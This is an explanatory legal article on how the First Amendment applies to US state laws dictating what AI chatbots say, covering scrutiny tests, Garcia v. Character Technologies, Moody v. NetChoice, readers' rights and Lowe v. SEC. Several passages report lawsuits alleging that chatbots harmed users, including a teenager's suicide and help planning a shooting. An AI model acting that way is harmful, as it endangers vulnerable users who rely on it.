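# First Amendment limits on laws about what AI systems say to users

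## The rules courts use to test laws that touch speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It applies to Congress, the states and their cities, and to courts when they award damages under state law. It does not apply to private companies, so an AI developer that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about explosives breaks no constitutional rule, but a state that orders the same refusal needs a reason that a court will accept. The First Amendment limits only United States law and has no bearing on, for example, a European rule on labelling synthetic images.

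State legislatures have lately passed many laws about what AI systems tell people. A law that requires, forbids or shapes what an AI system says or shows to a user is an output mandate, and such mandates fall roughly into four kinds:

- A required label or notice. New York makes the operator of an AI companion tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human.
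- A forbidden answer. Minnesota bars website operators and software developers from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).
- A duty to shape answers. Colorado's AI act, as the legislature first passed it in 2024, told developers of systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which can mean adjusting what a model puts out.
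- A licence or ban for a kind of advice. Illinois has since August 2025 barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it.

Some laws fit more than one of these categories. For example, a law that requires an AI system to refer suicidal users to a crisis line is partly a notice requirement and partly a rule that shapes the system's answer.

A judge who hears a challenge to a law about what AI systems say to users first asks whether the law regulates speech at all. If it does, the judge asks whether the law's application depends on what the speech says, and whether the speech belongs to one of the few kinds that the Constitution leaves unprotected or protects less. The answers determine which test the government has to pass. Lawyers spend much of a free speech case arguing over which test applies, because the choice often decides the result.

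### Speech or conduct

Most laws regulate conduct, but some of them also restrict speech. A city that bans outdoor fires can enforce the ban against a protester who burns a flag, because the ban is unrelated to the flag's message. A state can punish an offer to sell contraband, because the words are part of the crime. Lawyers call this speech incidental to conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about a counsellor's talk therapy, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the category to those two situations: words tied to a separate unlawful act, and expressive acts that the government restricts for reasons unrelated to their message.

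A legislature cannot avoid the stricter tests for laws that regulate speech by describing the speech as conduct. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state prosecuted Paul Cohen for disturbing the peace, an offence that people often commit by fighting, because he wore a jacket with a crude slogan against the military draft in a courthouse corridor. The slogan was his only "conduct", so the Court treated the case as punishment for speech and ruled for him. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) applied the same reasoning to a federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups. The ban is usually applied to people who send money or weapons, but the government had threatened people who wanted to teach the groups how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Court held that the ban regulated speech when applied to them. These cases would count against a state that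 defended a law dictating a chatbot's output as a rule about "product functions", provided that the chatbot's replies are speech, which is disputed.

### Content and viewpoint

The leading case on content-based laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which concerned an Arizona town's code that sorted outdoor signs by the information they carried. Signs directing people to an event could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour of its end. Political signs could be several times larger and stay up for months. A small church that needed signs to direct people to its services in borrowed rooms sued and won, even though the town had no ill will toward it. According to Constitutional Law Reporter (2015), a law is content based if it applies to speech because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed. A law with neutral wording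 also counts as content based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech.

Read literally, the definition of a content-based law covers nearly every law about what AI systems say to users. Whether a ban on nude images applies depends on what the image shows, and a ban on AI therapy applies only to conversations about mental health. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws compelling speech, meaning words the government requires a speaker to say or display, are usually content-based too, because the state dictates the content. A rule that every companion app must pause for ten minutes after three hours of use would be content-neutral, but few legislatures have wanted to pass only rules of that kind.

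Some justices thought *Reed* went too far. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* reports that Stephen Breyer wanted content discrimination to be a "rule of thumb" rather than an automatic trigger for the hardest test, and that Elena Kagan would have reserved that test for cases where there is a danger that the government has an illegitimate purpose. The Court itself retreated somewhat in 2022, when it held that Austin, Texas, could treat signs advertising something on the premises differently from signs advertising something elsewhere, even though an inspector has to read a sign to know which kind it is. The legal scholar Kozel (2022) observes that the definition of content neutrality remained elusive afterwards. Defenders of AI laws will rely on Kagan's 2026 statement, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, that the Court has "not infrequently" been less strict with content-based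 laws that raise no real concern about censorship.

A viewpoint-based law is a content-based law that favours one side of a question over another. A state law that forbade chatbots to discuss a coming election during the last month of the campaign would be content based. It would also be viewpoint based if it forbade them only to say that officials were rigging the election. The Supreme Court has said that governments must nearly always abstain from viewpoint-based laws.

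### Speech outside the protection

A few kinds of speech have never had First Amendment protection, and a government can usually ban them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Other decisions add "fighting words" (face-to-face insults likely to start a brawl), true threats and child sexual abuse material. If material is obscene only from a child's point of view, a state may keep it from minors but not from adults.

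The list of unprotected categories of speech is short, and the Court resists additions. A government that wants a new category has to show a long history of regulating that kind of speech, and it cannot create one by combining old categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), federal lawyers cited the laws against fraud and defamation and asked the Court to treat false statements in general as unprotected, but the Court refused. Falsity alone therefore does not put a chatbot's answer outside the First Amendment; the state has to show something more, such as a deceived buyer or a damaged reputation. California also failed when it tried to bar the sale of violent video games to minors. The games were not obscene, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that obscenity is so far the only category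 where the Court has let legislatures set different standards for adults and children.

A government may not discriminate by viewpoint, even within a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. For example, it can ban fighting words, but it cannot ban only those that express a view it dislikes.

Some protected speech gets less protection than the rest. The main example is commercial speech, such as advertising. Courts apply an intermediate standard, the Central Hudson test, to most laws on commercial speech and a more lenient one, Zauderer review, to some required factual disclosures.

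### The three tests

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test, to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would work. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to many laws that burden speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve an important interest, unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech receive rational-basis review. They need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and a court will uphold them on "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" that could support them.

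*Paxton* shows how much the choice of test matters. A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. A district court applied strict scrutiny and suspended the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software, which would burden adults less. A federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and upheld the age check. The U.S. Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that Texas was regulating material that children have no First Amendment right to see and that the burden on adults was only incidental. The law survived. The majority acknowledged that filters might work as well or better, but said intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means. Justice Kagan, dissenting,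 argued that a law triggered by the amount of sexual expression on a website regulates speech directly. She would have applied strict scrutiny, though she suspected that the law might survive it.

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny in the Supreme Court. The majority in *Paxton* counted only one free speech case, *Holder*, in which the Court had held that a law triggered the test and satisfied it. In 2015 the Court also upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, but only four of the five justices in that majority thought strict scrutiny applied. Laws have survived more often in lower courts. Adam Winkler's census of published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003, *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, found that 22% of free speech restrictions survived. That count is old and predates *Reed*, so it is only a rough guide to how an AI law would fare now.

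*Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska, 2026) examines 434 federal appeals involving intermediate scrutiny from 2006 to 2025. Challengers won 40% of them, compared with roughly 27% in an earlier study covering 1983 to 2005. In the newer set, they won 35% of the cases about content-neutral rules and 55% of those about commercial speech, a category likely to include many disputes over AI notices. These figures need some care because Valeska counts any relief for the challenger as a win, and the mix of laws that people sue over may have changed. Valeska also reads *Paxton* as a sign that the test could soften again.

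Nobody needs a dataset for rational-basis review. Challengers almost always lose.

### Stopping speech in advance

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government actions that stop speech before it happens, such as a censor's refusal or a judge's order not to publish. A fine comes after the words are out and after a trial, while a prior restraint can keep the public from ever seeing them. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court threw out an order against a scandal newspaper, and in 1971 it refused to stop the press from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Courts apply a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), however, the Court said film censors could operate if they decided quickly, went promptly to court and carried the burden of proof there. Output mandates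 mostly work through penalties after the fact, so they don't trigger this rule. A law that made a developer submit its chatbot's answers on some subject to an agency for approval would.

### Suing before anyone breaks the law

A company can wait for the state to sue it and then raise the First Amendment as a defence, but most would rather challenge the law first, in one of two ways. A facial challenge attacks the law in most or all of its uses. An as-applied challenge, like Cohen's over his jacket, concerns one party's speech and can leave the law in force for everyone else.

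Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep". This requires showing what the law covers and in what proportions. The website owners in *Paxton* complained that Texas might be demanding age checks even for the innocent pages of a covered site. The Court replied that they had not tried to show how many sites would separate those pages from the rest if they could. A challenge to a chatbot label law could face the same problem, since the law might cover both a sales assistant and a character in interactive fiction. Even if there were a good case against applying the law to the fictional character, the law as a whole could stand.

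The challenger also needs standing, which requires a credible threat of enforcement if the state has not yet acted against them. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos with AI, sued over a 2023 Minnesota law that made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes near an election. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) that he lacked standing, because the law covers only videos that a reasonable person would take for real and he had labelled his as parody.

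Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the case goes on. The judge weighs the challenger's chance of winning, the threat of irreparable harm to the challenger in the meantime, the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. If the challenger's showing of irreparable harm is weak, the judge can deny the request on that ground alone, without ruling on the free speech claim.

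In *Kohls*, Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted one of the videos without a label, did have standing. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction. She argued that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, as the Supreme Court has said. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit answered that a challenger must still show reasonable diligence, and that her delay undercut any claim of urgency. The court also declined to give guidance on the constitutional question, which counsel said the plaintiffs had hoped for.

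xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, met the same objection when it attacked Minnesota's nudification ban. The governor signed the ban on 7 May 2026, and xAI asked a federal court to block it on 29 July, three days before it took effect. The court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", wrote Judge Donovan Frank, in a passage that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News (2026) reported. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban for the length of xAI's appeal, in an order that Bot Mutiny describes as one sentence long and without reasons. The ban had gone from enforceable to suspended in four weeks, and neither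 court had explained whether it violates the First Amendment.

A court can also refuse to block a law because the challenger has not shown that it is likely to win. In March 2026, xAI failed for this reason to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was provisional, and xAI has appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the same judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail once the case developed further.

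## Whether an AI system's answer counts as protected speech

A company that challenges an output mandate must first show that the law restricts speech. If a chatbot's answers are not speech in the constitutional sense, a law about them is ordinary product regulation, like a rule about car brakes, and gets rational-basis review. Most challenges would then fail, because the state would not have to explain why the law singles out one topic or why a milder measure would not work.

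If chatbot output were not speech at all, it would have even less protection than obscenity, an unprotected category of speech where the rule against viewpoint discrimination still applies. A legislature could arguably order chatbots to praise its tax policy, and EFF, a digital rights group, warns that a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. A few challenges would still be possible. A company required to display a state-written warning could object to that as compelled speech, whatever the status of the chatbot's replies, and what a user types is plainly the user's speech.

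### Whose right it would be

The chatbot itself has no rights. The nearest precedent is *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which a couple who exhibited Blackie the Talking Cat for money challenged a business licence rule, partly on the ground that it violated Blackie's freedom of speech. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit said that a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights and that Blackie could speak for himself.

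Even if an AI system has no First Amendment rights, its developer, the user who prompts it and the person who reads its answer might. The developer chooses the training data, decides which sample answers to reward and writes rules about what the model should refuse, so it can argue that the answers are its own expression. The user who writes a prompt may be using the system to say something. Christopher Kohls's AI-made parodies, for example, are as much his speech as if he had hired an actor. The person who reads an answer has an interest in receiving it. The prompter and the reader are often the same person, such as a tenant asking about a lease, but a voter who reads a campaign leaflet drafted with AI is only a reader.

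Three lawyers discussed these rights at a congressional briefing in September 2026, and none of them thought the First Amendment was irrelevant (transcript in NetCaucus 2026). Corbin Barthold, of the trade association NetChoice, put the reader's rights first and said he deliberately left the developer's for last. Kate Ruane, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, agreed that the speech interests belong particularly to users. Megan Iorio, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thought that some of a developer's choices are expressive and many are not, and said the whole difficulty is telling them apart.

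Who holds the right matters because different laws burden different people. A ban on answers about mental health keeps information from readers, while a label telling them that they are talking to a machine gives them information. A challenge to a label therefore has to rest mainly on the developer's rights, which are the most disputed of the three.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The first court to consider whether an AI system's answers are protected speech postponed deciding the question. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, on several grounds, including wrongful death. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida,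 to dismiss the case under the First Amendment.

Character AI made two main arguments, according to *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The first was that the chatbot's words were speech that fell into no unprotected category, and that courts regularly dismiss suits that blame a media company's speech for a suicide or a killing. The second was that a win for Garcia would violate the right of the app's users to receive speech, partly because she wanted a court order changing how the chatbots work. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman found it interesting that the company, as the judge described its argument, relied on its users' rights and not on a right of its own to publish.

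Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights. She also argued that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate a message, and cited Blackie's case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

In her ruling of 21 May 2025, Judge Conway agreed with Character Technologies that it could assert its users' rights. Litigants can normally assert only their own rights, but courts make an exception for sellers when a restriction interferes with their dealings with customers. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it barred her from selling to. Judge Conway held that Character Technologies was in a similar position.

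The remaining question was whether there was any speech for the users to receive. The company had compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, and courts protect interactions with both. Judge Conway said the company also had to show how its chatbots resembled those media, and that it had not explained why words strung together by a large language model (a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) are speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

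Judge Conway's inference that words, like conduct, must be expressive before they count as speech is open to doubt. Courts ask about a person's intent when they decide whether conduct, such as burning a flag, is expressive, and she accepted that this test belongs to conduct. Courts do not usually make the author of a pamphlet prove that its words are expressive, and according to one of the opinions she cited, pure speech has never needed a particular message.

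Judge Conway declined to accept the company's speech defence on a motion to dismiss, which comes before the evidence, so the company can raise it again later. Some reports treated her refusal as a final ruling, including Courthouse News, which wrote that she had said the company's language models "are not speech". A news report carried by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University) avoided that mistake but slightly overstated her position in the other direction. It said she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, when she had written only of their "purported" right.

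The free speech group FIRE wanted an appeals court to decide the question immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) pointed out that early decisions about a new medium influence later ones. The history of film gives that worry some support. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that films were a business and not part of the press, and it did not reverse itself until 1952. But the parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question. A district judge's order does not bind other judges, so the next court can decide the question for itself.

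### Editorial choice and Justice Barrett's question

Judge Conway based her doubt on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, demote or label their users' posts. NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But a majority also explained that, under the First Amendment, a company is expressing itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it picks which letters to print. A state may not override those choices because it would prefer a different balance of views.

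Lawyers disagree about how much weight this explanation carries. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, treats it as non-binding remarks in a case that mostly avoided the constitutional question. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, concedes that the result of the case did not depend on the explanation but notes that a majority joined it to steer the lower courts. Lower courts are unlikely to ignore such guidance.

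The majority set aside feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a concurring opinion. If engineers write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, she reasoned, the algorithm only carries out a human choice. But a platform's owners might instead "hand the reins" to an AI tool, telling it to remove "hateful" posts and letting it work out which posts those are. Barrett asked, without answering, whether any human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice. Judge Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked, for the time being, more like this second case.

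Barthold thinks this is wrong on both the facts and the law. Developers make many choices that shape what a model will say, and the public holds them responsible for the results. When Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, people took them as a sign of Google's opinions, and Google changed the system. He also argues that judges could never decide how much human choice is enough. His examples are Jackson Pollock, who did not know where each drop of paint would land, and an editor who runs an article as a favour to a friend or because of a coin flip.

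These examples show that a speaker need not control every detail. They do less to show that a company speaks through each of the millions of replies its model gives, most of which nobody at the company will ever see. Much depends on whether a court looks at the system or at the single answer. The developer's claim is strongest when a law overrides a rule that the developer adopted on purpose. If a state forbade chatbots to decline partisan questions, a developer that had trained its model to decline them could say that the state was replacing its editorial policy, as Texas had tried to do to the platforms. (xAI makes a claim of this kind about its training choices.)

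A developer's claim that its AI system's output is its own protected speech is weaker when a law forbids output that the developer is trying to prevent. In its case against Minnesota's nudification ban, xAI told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company can hardly call images its own message if it says it works to block them. It can still argue that the law also covers images it would allow, or that the law restricts its users.

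Thayer reads the majority's reservation about feeds as weighing against protection for chatbots, because they mainly respond to prompts. But the reservation covers only feeds that respond "solely" to how users act online, and the large commercial chatbots also follow rules their developers wrote about weapons, medical questions, tone and much else. The reservation would fit a companion app better if its maker had tuned it to give each user whatever keeps that user talking and had set no other standard. Whether any companion app works this way is a question of fact that no court has yet examined with evidence.

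### The right to receive information

The Supreme Court has held many times that the First Amendment protects people who want to hear or read something, as well as those who want to say it. A reader's claim therefore doesn't depend on the argument about editorial choice. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Court struck down a town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets because each householder, not the town, should decide whether to take one. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, relying heavily on patients' interest in knowing them.

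The most useful case for AI companies is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), because it shows that a reader's First Amendment claim can succeed even where the speaker has none. Federal law required the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was expecting an issue of the *Peking Review*, sued instead of returning the card, and he won. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the senders were foreign governments whose own First Amendment claims were doubtful. That did not matter, because the addressees were asserting their own rights.

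This reasoning has a gap when applied to chatbots. The cases establish that the speaker needs no constitutional rights, but they do not quite establish that there needn't be a human speaker. A person wrote the magazine in *Lamont*. Barthold's example at the briefing was also a person, Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he is dead and was never an American.

Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, tries to close the gap by testing instead whether what reached the user carried meaning, regardless of what produced it. A chatbot's explanation of a lease easily passes this test. The test fits the Court's stated reasons for protecting readers, which concern their freedom to weigh ideas for themselves, because a tenant weighs the explanation in the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. Santiago remarks that the court in Blackie's case denied rights to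 the cat but did not address the rights of a person who wanted to listen to it.

A right to receive information can also stop a state from pressuring the supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book, because the conviction did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has read, which leaves the public with fewer books, including fewer that the state cannot ban. A state that made developers strictly liable for every harmful answer would give them a similar reason to have their models refuse whole subjects.

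The danger is that the right has no obvious limit. If any rule that affects a chatbot's words restricts its readers, then almost every consumer protection law for chatbots is a speech restriction. Dobson Santiago proposes that the right cover the ideas and information a system conveys but not its functional design, such as the absence of an age check. He admits that this line is fragile. If a company builds a companion to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative language, the design defect is what the companion says. A court could then reach whichever result it wanted by calling a rule against that language either a design rule or censorship.

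### Computer code as speech

Lawyers for AI companies also cite older decisions holding that computer code can be speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licence was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision is not a precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about source code, and that decision still stands.

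*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) suggests that an AI system's answer could count as speech and still receive limited protection. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, in violation of a federal statute. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech, since a person can read code and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, and the statute targeted that function. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order against the magazine. It also distinguished its decision in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which had denied protection to trading software whose signals users were supposed to obey without thinking.

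These cases matter little for a chatbot's answer in plain English, because no special rule is needed to show that English sentences can convey ideas. They matter more for material other than ordinary prose. The reasoning in *Junger* applies poorly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because programmers don't read them to exchange ideas. When an AI agent sends the commands that buy an airline ticket, a law about those commands is aimed at what they do, and under *Corley* it would probably face the middle test at most. If a chatbot writes working malware, people can read the code and computers can run it, and a state could target what the code does when run while leaving people free to discuss the text.

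### Whether speech needs a speaker

Scholars had set out the main positions before the question reached a court. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson were inclined to think that the First Amendment protects the output of generative AI. They agreed that the programs have no rights. They thought the developer's rights might be enough to protect the output, but put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak with the tool's help.

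Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a system such as ChatGPT produces a text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer does not know what the system will say and is not trying to say it. The same model will explain to one user why the moon landings were real and write an essay for another claiming they were faked, and it would be odd to attribute both to the company. If the user asked because she did not know the answer, the answer is not her speech either. Salib also worries that if outputs are fully protected, a law against answers that help someone make a biological weapon would have to pass strict scrutiny.

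His point about contradictory answers is a good one, but precedent weakens it. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston, the Supreme Court held that organisers keep their protection even if they let in many different voices and do not edit them into a single message. Barthold relies on this holding, but the voices in a parade belong to the marchers, and a chatbot's reply has no comparable speaker behind it.

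Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that protection depends on whether the expression communicates something, so no one has to find a human speaker, a search he calls a "side quest". Courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and fiction, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, they protected a player's interactions with computer-controlled characters.

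Lyons's examples are weaker than his principle. An anonymous pamphlet still has an author, and characters in the games of 2011 mostly spoke lines that a writer had typed, with the player's choices only determining which lines came up. *Brown* did not involve sentences that no person had composed, which is the difference Judge Conway wanted the company to discuss. Still, the Court said in *Brown* that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. That makes it hard to argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover a new medium until someone shows that it should.

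Thayer does not go as far as Salib. He argues that chatbots have weak protection, partly because they are not a "modern public square", the Supreme Court's 2017 description of social media. He says a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is, but the First Amendment protects diaries. It also protected a man whom Georgia prosecuted for keeping obscene films at home, in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), one of the Court's strongest statements of the right to receive information. Thayer also cites *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese parent to sell it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, so the case cannot show that algorithms fall outside it. Thayer advises legislators to avoid content-based rules and to require accounts and age checks for all chatbots alike.

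Holding that the First Amendment covers chatbot answers would probably do less harm than feared, because coverage only decides which test a law must pass. Some laws would pass, as the ban on aid to terrorist groups did in *Holder*. A law against step-by-step help with biological weapons would serve a stronger government interest than that ban and restrict less speech that anyone would want to defend. Fraud, defamation and speech integral to a crime would remain unprotected when they come from a chatbot. The effects of denying coverage would be harder to limit, since it would also remove the protection against viewpoint-based laws. For that reason, and because the cases on readers' rights are numerous and old, courts seem more likely in the end to cover ordinary chatbot answers than to exclude them. They may well rely on users' rights and say little about the developer's.

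### Rulings since the summer of 2026

The closest recent decision went against speech protection, though it concerns social media feeds. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to children without a parent's consent. He ruled that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* describes a further refusal, in which the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the first ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to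 recommend one.

A state could try to extend the mirror argument to companion chatbots, which also adapt to what each user seems to want. But a user whose chatbot is barred from answering a question loses the answer itself, whereas a child who loses the personalised feed can still look up the same posts, all of which other people wrote.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons for its order on Minnesota's nudification ban, which leaves the question open, and the state has asked the trial judge to dismiss xAI's suit, according to the list of filings in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. About a dozen death and injury suits against OpenAI are proceeding together in a California state court. In a federal case over the shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack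 argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

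## Investment advice: general publications and personal counsel

Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, a state may be able to require a licence for some of them. States license lawyers and doctors, whose work is largely talking to people, but they may not license newspapers. Lawyers usually start with a case about stock market newsletters when deciding which kinds of speech a state can license.

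### The adviser who lost his registration

Federal law requires most people who sell investment advice to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The U.S. Supreme Court case *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) concerned Christopher Lowe, whose small firm registered in 1974. Courts later convicted him of misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, stealing from a bank, and working as an adviser without filing the application New York required. In 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser.

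Lowe went on selling newsletters. The main one contained commentary on the stock and bullion markets and recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular stocks. It had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers over time. Lowe advertised it as appearing twice a month but published only eight issues in fifteen months, and subscribers complained about this at trial. Nobody showed that the newsletters contained anything false, or that Lowe traded in the stocks he wrote about. The SEC still sought a permanent injunction against the newsletters because he was giving investment advice without being registered.

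The trial judge let Lowe keep publishing but barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court ruled for the SEC because it saw no difference between stopping Lowe from selling his views on particular stocks and stopping a disbarred lawyer from selling legal advice. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the injunction. All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe, but only three of them answered that question. Lowe did not contest the ban on a telephone hotline for personal advice, so no justice had to rule on it.

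### How the majority read the statute

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, "either directly or through publications or writings", on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Lowe met that definition. But the definition has a publisher's exclusion, which covers the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

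Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, relied on the Act's history to work out what the exclusion meant. Investment counsellors had told Congress in 1940 that theirs was a personal service, and one had called it "tailor-made". The House committee had written about the "personalized character" of advisers' work. Congress also knew that the Supreme Court had recently struck down a city's permit system for handing out literature. Stevens concluded that Congress meant to regulate people who fit their advice to a client and to leave the press alone. He held that Lowe's newsletters met each part of the exclusion:

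- "Bona fide" means genuine. A genuine publication offers disinterested commentary and does not promote stocks in which its publisher has an interest. The phrase describes the publication and not the publisher, so Lowe's convictions were irrelevant.
- "General and regular circulation" means that the publisher offers the work to the public at large and does not time it to particular market events. Lowe's erratic schedule was regular enough.
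- The advice must also be impersonal. That word is not in the exclusion, and Stevens took it from the purpose of the Act. He thought it significant that Lowe had no authority over his subscribers' money and no individual dealings with them about their investments.

Because the majority found that Lowe was not an "investment adviser" under the Act, it did not need to decide what the First Amendment would have allowed. The SEC had pointed out that some advisers regularly send the same untailored newsletter to several clients. Stevens declined to say how the Act treats them because nobody had accused Lowe of doing this.

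### Justice White's test

Justice Byron White, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice William Rehnquist, thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Congress had expressly covered advice given "through publications", and those words would have very little effect if every impersonal publication fell outside the Act. In the Act's first year, 165 of about 750 registered advisers reported that they sold only uniform publications. White therefore treated Lowe as an adviser and had to consider whether the government could stop him from publishing.

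White would not let the legislature decide where the regulation of a profession ends and the regulation of speech begins. If it could, he wrote, Congress might declare editorial writers fiduciaries (people who owe others a duty of loyalty) and forbid unqualified ones to publish. He drew on a 1945 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a state could forbid people to practise medicine without a licence but could not make it a crime to urge others to follow or reject a school of medical thought.

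Under White's test, a person practises a profession if he "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and purports to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's own needs and circumstances. His speech is then incidental to his work, and an ordinary licensing law raises no First Amendment problem. If there is no such personal connection, and the speaker does not purport to exercise judgment for a particular person whose circumstances he knows directly, the law regulates speaking or publishing and must satisfy the First Amendment.

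The injunction against Lowe failed this test. White did not decide whether the newsletters were commercial speech, because he thought the ban would fail even the weaker test for commercial speech. The ban covered honest advice as well as dishonest advice, and the SEC could have prosecuted fraud instead.

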